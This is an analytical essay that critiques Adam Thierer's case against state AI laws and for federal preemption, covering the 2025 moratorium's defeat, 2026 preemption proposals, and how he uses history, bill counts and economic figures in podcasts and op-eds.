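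The figure would be much lower if one change satisfied several states, and states do copy each other. Thierer says that many of the bills modelled on Colorado's were almost identical. In July 2026 Illinois adopted an AI law modelled on those of California and New York. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes this as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Some rules do differ. Since October, for example, Connecticut has required employers to say in layoff notices whether AI was involved. A company's burden depends on how much the laws in force differ, and the number of bills is a poor measure of that.

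Thierer also makes nearly the opposite complaint, that California and New York will impose one strict standard on everyone because companies find it easiest to follow the toughest rule everywhere. If so, companies will face fewer conflicting rules than he fears. That leaves a reasonable objection about democracy, since Texans can't vote for California's lawmakers, but this objection would apply even if California's rules cost nothing.

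The same op-ed cites a forecast that Colorado would lose over 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in tech-sector output under its 2024 law. The state replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody will be able to check that forecast against actual results. The law also burdened small firms less than his argument suggests, because it exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments, provided they didn't train the system on their own data.

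### The learning period

R Street published Thierer's proposal for a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, and he promoted it in interviews in 2024 and 2025. The moratorium would put state AI laws on hold while officials and companies found out what worked. It would in effect guarantee the lag between technology and law, known as the pacing problem, that he values.

Thierer had little success at first in his push for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2024 he told Frazier and colleagues that he had received "a very icy reception" when he asked the House task force for it. The task force recommended a study instead, which he called "chickening out". In April 2025 he still knew of no bill in Congress that included preemption.

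He offered two precedents that spring. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 temporarily stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on internet access, and Congress later made the ban permanent. Federal law also limits the regulation of commercial space travel so that the market can develop. The tax law is the better comparison because it restrained the states, though only over one kind of tax. The space moratorium mainly keeps the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules to protect paying passengers. The agency still licenses launches, so rocket companies operate under the kind of prior approval that Thierer opposes for AI, even during this learning period.

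In the April interview he acknowledged that the scope of a moratorium was "enormously challenging" to define, because AI affects every sector and states regard civil rights and consumer protection as their own business. He thought frontier models would be easier, since Congress could use a threshold of around 10 to the 24th power, apparently a measure of the compute used in training. At Brookings he had said he knew of no workable threshold. If compute is too crude a measure for deciding which models to regulate, the same objection applies to using it to decide which models to protect from regulation.

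The proposal the House passed on 22 May 2025 was far wider. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide to the bill, explains its exceptions. States could still remove obstacles to AI, and they could apply a general law to AI if that law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.

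Even the guide's example shows how hard the line was to draw. It suggests that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, and its definition included ordinary statistical modelling. Unless the state applied the same requirement to loans decided in other ways, a court might well have blocked the law the guide recommends.

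### Ninety-nine to one

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. According to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), they then shortened it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, also a Republican, argued that the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit children and artists. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

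The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, Thierer's side failed to win a simple majority in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Thierer discussed the moratorium's defeat the next day with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on the first episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) lists the bill's confusing language and the Republican split over technology among the subjects discussed. The speakers also considered whether Congress had failed to act because it was broken or because it had chosen not to. Thierer usually blames dysfunction, but he also thinks slow lawmaking helps new technology, which would give Congress a respectable reason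 to do nothing. He has also discussed preemption on a Federalist Society podcast with Scott Babwah Brennen, who criticizes his view.

### Preemption without a replacement

Critics of the moratorium objected most to what would follow it. Several state legislators and Gary Marcus answered Thierer by name in a joint letter. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues call one national law versus a patchwork of state laws a false choice, because there was almost no national law. They overstate the moratorium's effect when they write that it would undo all state privacy legislation, since general privacy laws would have survived, but they are right that it would have blocked many laws on election deepfakes. The third step of Thierer's own method is to fill gaps in existing law, and the states were doing most of that.

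The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubt that the patchwork of state rules is much of a burden. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier 2025), they point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. Their argument holds up well for Google but poorly for a start-up with no legal department. Cars and drugs are also awkward examples because federal standards displace many state rules for both, though Congress did give companies in those industries a national standard to follow.

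Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes the most careful case against Thierer. He accepts that premature state rules can do lasting damage, and that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI. He also accepts that Congress may sometimes remove state rules without replacing them, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Thierer also cites. But that law covered only airlines' rates, routes and services, and Congress passed it after decades of experience with air travel. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Bullock would therefore preempt narrow categories of state law, match those categories to whatever federal rules Congress adopts, and perhaps limit the preemption to two years.

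He also shows that "learning period" is an odd name for the moratorium, because if no state may regulate AI, nobody can learn which state rules help and which harm. Thierer would answer that people can learn from using the technology, and that fifty experiments on one national market are too expensive. Yet he defends his own method as "messy, because all decentralization is messy", and it is hard to see why he tolerates mess among agencies and courts but not among states.

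Thierer says he does not favour anarchy, and the claim is fair for ordinary uses of AI. Under the moratorium, a bank whose software turned away borrowers because of their race would still have broken civil rights law. Federal agencies would have kept their powers, and Congress could have passed new laws at any time.

The claim is weaker for frontier models. Discrimination and fraud statutes do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report losing control of one. In his 2025 testimony, Thierer asks Congress to preempt state rules on these models expressly, but treats new federal duties as something Congress might consider. If Congress only preempted state rules, the systems whose failures could be worst would be subject to no binding safety rule in advance, only to voluntary standards and to lawsuits after an accident. His position would be much easier to defend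 if he made preemption of state frontier laws conditional on a federal transparency rule, which he has said he could accept.

### The price of preemption in 2026

In November 2025, Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress, and in 2026 they began to offer concessions in return.

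In June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets laws on AI development, a scope close to the distinction Thierer had drawn between developing AI and using it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

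The White House was reportedly considering a different bargain, in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in exchange for some preemption. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected it in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They argued that the safety bills would violate free speech and that the companies would get only "Swiss cheese" preemption, full of holes.

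By September, the federal rules proposed alongside an override of state AI laws had become stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A power to block models comes close to the licensing that Thierer opposes. He has often warned that fifty states might regulate AI badly, but a single national policy can also be strict, and developers can't avoid it by moving to another state. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus for any of these measures, and Trump still opposed regulation.

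Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that Democrats will prefer investigations to a comprehensive AI law, and that states will add more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) is more hopeful because he thinks the threat of a presidential veto could push Democrats who want heavy regulation towards a lighter federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also considers a federal standard possible but doesn't expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. Colorado's new law is due to take effect two days before the new Congress takes office.

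## How he uses history, figures and language with general audiences

On podcasts, Thierer talks about the American internet of the 1990s, Europe's technology companies and nuclear power, and he keeps a running count of AI bills. He rarely explains the details of a preemption bill, and most listeners will remember his case for the comparisons and numbers.

### The internet of the 1990s

Thierer argues that light national rules gave the United States its lead online. At an Aspen panel in August 2024, published as Technology Policy Institute's *How Should We Regulate the Digital World?* (2024), he recalled a speech that Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, had given in the same town 25 years earlier. Magaziner had led the drafting of the administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which called for a "market driven arena, not a regulated industry". Thierer also credits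 the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which contained Section 230, the law shielding websites from liability for users' posts. As evidence that the policy worked, he cites the fact that 18 of the 25 largest digital technology companies are based in the United States.

Nico Perrino, the host of FIRE's podcast, doubted this history when Thierer appeared in March 2025. According to the transcript of *A tech policy bonanza! The FCC, FTC, AI regulations, and more*, Perrino pointed out that the 1990s also produced the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed almost without dissent after a panic about online pornography. The Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecent material in 1997. Perrino asked whether a bad national AI law might also lead to a court ruling that protected speech for decades. Ari Cohn, FIRE's lead counsel for technology policy, was more afraid of a law "just good enough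 to make challenging it very difficult".

Thierer answered that it was "kind of irrelevant" whether the country had got internet policy right by design or by accident. He admitted exceptions, including the obscenity rules and the government's fight against encryption ("That was terrible, but we won").

Section 230 and the indecency ban belonged to the same part of the same law. If judges had to protect the internet from Congress, the 1990s are a better argument for strong courts than for a new national framework. Thierer shares some of this worry about Congress. He told Perrino that it might replace hundreds of state rules with "one big worse rule", and that today's Congress would gut Section 230 if it reopened it.

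American success also has a rival explanation. The federal government had paid for the early networks, California's venture capitalists were experienced, and a new website could reach a huge market in one language. Regulation helped too. From the 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped telephone companies from shutting out firms that sold data services over their lines, and thousands of small internet providers later depended on that access. Section 230 surely helped sites that host reviews and comments, but it can't explain all of America's lead.

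Section 230 may not protect AI developers. As Cohn explained on the podcast, its main protection covers only information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer may need a different legal protection.

### Europe

Thierer usually uses Europe as his cautionary example. He told Pethokoukis that Europe was "Exhibit A" for what happens when worst-case thinking drives technology policy, because companies "respond to incentives and they flee". On the FIRE podcast, he said that European rules had entrenched the American giants, since only they could afford the lawyers.

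In the notes to another podcast, posted by R Street Institute, he says "you can't even name" a company that is a digital innovator in Europe today. But in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, a *Weekend Interview*, he marvels that anyone who hears a song can find it at once on Spotify, which is Swedish. The Dutch company ASML also makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany has the software company SAP, and France has the AI developer Mistral. At Aspen, where the audience knew the industry, he said they could name "a couple, because there are a few".

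The gap with the United States is real, but its cause is disputed. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's digital rules explain little of it. She blames a market still divided by language and national law, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and immigration policies that attract too few skilled people. The timing supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, and EU law had shielded websites from liability since 2000, though more narrowly than American law did. Thierer could reply that Europe's first privacy directive dates from 1995, and that heavy rules can make a weak industry weaker.

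If fragmentation held Europe back, as Bradford argues, then regulation as such did less damage than Thierer says, and 50 different state AI laws are a more serious danger. Thierer would then have a better argument for a single national policy, though he would have to give up a slogan about Brussels.

At Aspen, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations countered that Europe leads in green energy, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. She said the United States had fallen behind in batteries and semiconductors because 83 percent of venture capital between 1995 and 2019 went into information technology and life sciences. Pharmaceuticals are an awkward case for Thierer because no industry faces stricter prior approval. Duffy also questioned whether innovation should mean enormous companies with enormous revenues. Thierer replied that innovation "just isn't about the big numbers for big companies"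 and that it had given every person a soapbox. This was a fair answer, but the evidence he had offered a few minutes earlier was mostly large figures for large companies.

### Nuclear power

Thierer calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed, and he compares limits on compute to the rules he blames. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the United States still runs more than 90 reactors, which supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. He can defend the narrower claim that the country almost stopped building reactors after the 1970s and that regulation made each one slower and more expensive to build.

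Thierer offers no evidence in the interview on how much regulation contributed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building more than doubled by 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of that. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and natural gas later became cheap. Utilities were cancelling reactor orders years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

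Germany would be a better example for him. It closed its last three working reactors in April 2023 for political reasons while it was still burning coal, and coal smoke kills people who can't be individually identified. Those deaths are the kind of hidden harm he accuses regulators of ignoring. The example's implications for AI are harder to judge. Reactors in rich countries have killed very few people, but they have always operated under licences, so their record can't show how safe they would have been without licensing.

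### Counting the bills

In May 2024 Thierer, citing the tracking service MultiState, told Pethokoukis that 738 AI bills were pending, 111 of which he thought were federal. By August he was saying roughly 800. He repeated the figure of 800 to FIRE's listeners in March 2025, and on 1 April he told Frazier and colleagues there were over 900. According to a description of a March 2026 podcast, DC EKG's *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026), there were more than a thousand state bills.

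These figures understate the growth. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. Legislators had therefore introduced most of the 800 bills counted in March 2025 in about ten weeks. Thierer was right to call that extraordinary.

He was less careful about what the bills would do. On the FIRE podcast he described the "vast majority" as state regulatory measures. But MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the tracker defines an AI bill very broadly. It includes bills that set up study committees, pay for AI education, attract AI investment, or create a "right to compute". It also includes bills for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision. Thierer has praised Utah's sandbox, so the total he warns about includes bills of a kind he supports.

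Organisations with narrower definitions found far fewer bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' AI. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 measures by late June 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures found 589 aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

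Most bills also fail. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives that year's final totals, which are in the table beside the other counts.

| Count | What it includes | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | State bills, broad definition | 634 | 99 |
| MultiState, 2025 | State bills, broad definition | 1,208 | 144, of which 28 put mandates on private companies |
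| State legislatures' conference, 2025 | Private-sector bills | 589 | Not given |
| Brookings, to 27 June 2025 | AI measures | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | Not given |

About one bill in 43 became a law that imposed AI rules on private companies. Many of those laws were narrow. One in Oregon, for example, bars anything that isn't human from using the title "nurse". Nearly half of the year's new laws dealt with deepfakes, which Thierer agrees may need new rules.

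A small number of laws can still impose large costs, particularly when they come from California or New York, and companies have to track bills that might pass. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state legislators have retreated from sweeping measures and returned with more targeted ones. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law, and finds their requirements more aggressive than before. A business owner would learn much more from a count of such mandates than from the more dramatic figure of a thousand bills.

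### Section 230 and a tenth of the economy

On the FIRE podcast, Thierer called Section 230 the "policy secret sauce" of the digital revolution. When Perrino joked that people were retiring on it, Thierer said the "Bureau of Economic Statistics" had found that "it constituted 10 percent of GDP", with "$4 trillion of gross value added output".

He had given the same figures correctly at Aspen seven months earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had estimated that in 2022 the American digital economy produced $4 trillion of gross output and $2.6 trillion of value added, or 10 percent of GDP. Gross output counts every sale, including sales between firms, so it counts some production twice. Value added subtracts what a firm buys from others, and only value added can be compared with GDP. In an economy of about $26 trillion, $4 trillion would be over 15 percent.

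The more serious slip is that "it" seemed to refer to Section 230. The Bureau's digital economy includes computer hardware, software, telephone and internet service, cloud computing and online shopping. Much of this would exist if Congress had never passed Section 230, because a company that sells laptops doesn't need protection from liability for its users' posts. Thierer may have misspoken and meant the digital revolution, but a listener would have come away believing that the government had credited a tenth of the economy to one statute, when it has never tried to measure the statute's contribution.

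### Klingons, chickens and telephones

Thierer is entertaining, and he often uses jokes as arguments. He told Pethokoukis that people were exhausted by "Chicken-Littleism", a reference to the folk-tale hen who thinks the sky is falling. He calls Gary Marcus, who favours an AI agency, an "AI worrywart". He uses these labels to dismiss fears as foolish before anyone has looked at the evidence for them. Other phrases are more informative, such as "One man's pacing problem is another man's pacing benefit", which sums up his view of slow legislation in a form that people can remember and dispute.

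His anecdotes usually describe scarcity. He recalls cassette tapes, paper maps and long-distance phone bills, and says his daughter once asked why people "hang up" a phone. On the FIRE podcast he remembered counting cable channels for a publication on media ownership, first 50, then 500, then thousands, until there was no point in counting. These stories are persuasive because anyone over 40 can confirm them from memory. But the technologies in them turned out well, so they can't help a listener judge one whose outcome is unknown. Thierer tells fewer stories about the digital revolution's problems, though he admits in the *Weekend Interview* that it "has not been all sunshine and roses".

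Thierer usually aims his science fiction references at people in power. Asked to summarise the Trump administration's communications policy, he cited "the old Klingon proverb that revenge is a dish best served cold", from *Star Trek*. He was talking about Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the FCC, who wanted to reinterpret Section 230 and had written to Google about complaints that YouTube TV was excluding religious programming. Thierer called this "mafioso politics" and a "shakedown racket". He said no platform in history had offered more religious programming for free. He had worked on two conservative projects to abolish or shrink the FCC, and he called it "insane" that conservatives now wanted to give it more power.

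He was equally firm about the Federal Trade Commission, whose Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had invited complaints from victims of "tech censorship". Thierer said a platform's editorial decisions are speech, and are not an unfair trade practice unless somebody deceives users. These attacks are good evidence that he holds his principles sincerely, because he lost friends on his own side over them. They came more than a year before he objected to the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

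### How the audience changes the argument

Thierer meets almost no resistance from Pethokoukis, a fellow free-market writer, and at one point says the two are "in violent agreement". When Pethokoukis asks how Washington would have reacted had a Chinese company released ChatGPT first, Thierer replies that he has already borrowed the host's "Sputnik moment" line for testimony to Congress. Nobody asks how he knows that regulation caused Europe's problems. Even so, he concedes that some of the narrower federal AI bills are "on the merits, not terrible".

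Thierer concedes more when he talks with opponents. At Brookings he accepted some registration of AI models, and at Aspen he told Duffy that the information age had brought some serious problems. He also exaggerated at Aspen, saying that under the EU's AI Act "everything is high risk", although the Act puts most systems in lower tiers with few or no duties.

Thierer seems to adjust to what listeners know as much as to whether they agree with him, though a handful of appearances on different subjects can't prove it. A sympathetic host doesn't always make him sharper. Kevin Frazier of *Lawfare* has written with him and shares much of his outlook, but many *Lawfare* listeners are lawyers. With Frazier, he dwelt on the difficulty of defining the scope of preemption and was open to giving agencies more money and expertise. In August 2025 he talked to two hosts who work on responsible AI, and EqualAI's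 summary, *Adam Thierer on AI, Innovation & Tech Policy*, emphasises AI literacy and regulation that consumers can understand.

He can be harsher in print. He and a colleague put "AI Authoritarianism" in the title of their September 2026 attack on the bill to ban superintelligence.

### The jobs op-ed

Thierer's July 2026 article for CapX, reposted by R Street Institute, is a good example of how he writes for the public. It opens with four frightening headlines about robots and work, then reveals that they date from 2015 and 2016, "yet the sky never fell". He then lists failed predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who now earn over $500,000 on average in the United States. The researcher Ethan Mollick bet that robots would halve warehouse employment to 450,000 within ten years, but it doubled to about 1.8 million.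 Thierer argues that governments should drop their grand plans for the labour market and "clear away barriers to economic dynamism".

The failed predictions Thierer cites are a useful warning, but he overstates one of the failures. In 2013, Oxford researchers put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation, and Thierer says events proved them wrong. They estimated which jobs computers might be technically able to do, not how many people would lose work, and the period they had in mind, perhaps a decade or two, hasn't ended.

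He cites Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce, to explain why jobs survive. Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more people buy. If AI halves the hours needed to produce something, customers must buy twice as much of it to keep total hours the same. Demand for warehousing grew that fast, but demand for food didn't when farmers bought tractors, and farm employment collapsed.

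He also argues that human wants are unlimited, so there is no fixed amount of work. The op-ed links this point to *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The economics is standard, but Thierer, who faults the media and academics for their incentives, doesn't mention that the firm invests in AI companies. Alarm about jobs also comes from the technology industry. His colleague Nicholas Thielman and Justin Callais write in the R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* (2026) that technology executives have stoked it by predicting the loss of half of all entry-level jobs within five years.

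Labour-market data mostly support Thierer so far. He cites a Vanguard report that found jobs and real wages were growing faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI automation than elsewhere. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* column reporting that software employment, supposedly among the most vulnerable, was at a record high. He also quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which found that an occupation's exposure to AI did not automatically lead to job losses in the short term. The Bank's data end in 2024, so they miss the period when AI agents spread through offices.

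Averages can also hide losses among beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 13 percent relative to that of less exposed workers, while employment among older people in the same occupations held steady. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the fall. But the same pattern would appear if firms kept their experienced staff and stopped hiring graduates, and it would barely show in total employment at first.

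Thierer cites an MIT report on how many of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) accepts a similar figure, that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in such occupations, but warns that AI may greatly speed up the change. Those occupations appeared over almost eight decades, and a bookkeeper who loses her job at 50 has about 15 years left to work, so much depends on how quickly new kinds of work appear.

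Thierer says planners "have no idea what the future holds", yet he confidently predicts that AI will create new jobs. If nobody knows what will happen, some insurance looks sensible, and Tawil argues that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which forecast is right. Thierer would reply that programmes built for the wrong shock waste money and make it harder for workers to adapt. That is a good objection to an expensive programme, but a weak one to benefits paid only when people lose their jobs.

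An earlier op-ed he wrote with Neil Chilson is structured differently. Bloomberg Government's *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition* (2023) starts with President Biden's executive order and moves quickly to costs, including an EU estimate that certain provisions of the AI Act could cost a developer €193,000 to €330,000 up front. It is duller than the CapX article and more generous to the other side. Thierer and Chilson grant that some anxieties about AI are reasonable, distinguish software that drives cars from software that makes Instagram posts, and suggest that companies audit their own systems. His first op-ed for The Hill, in 2021, also focused on policy from the start.

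The CapX article makes no comparable concession and proposes nothing specific for workers AI does displace. Thielman's midterm analysis from R Street Institute is more practical. He too sees no clear evidence that AI is affecting the labour market, but he suggests that Congress reward states for recognising each other's occupational licences, so that people who lose their jobs can look for work in other states.
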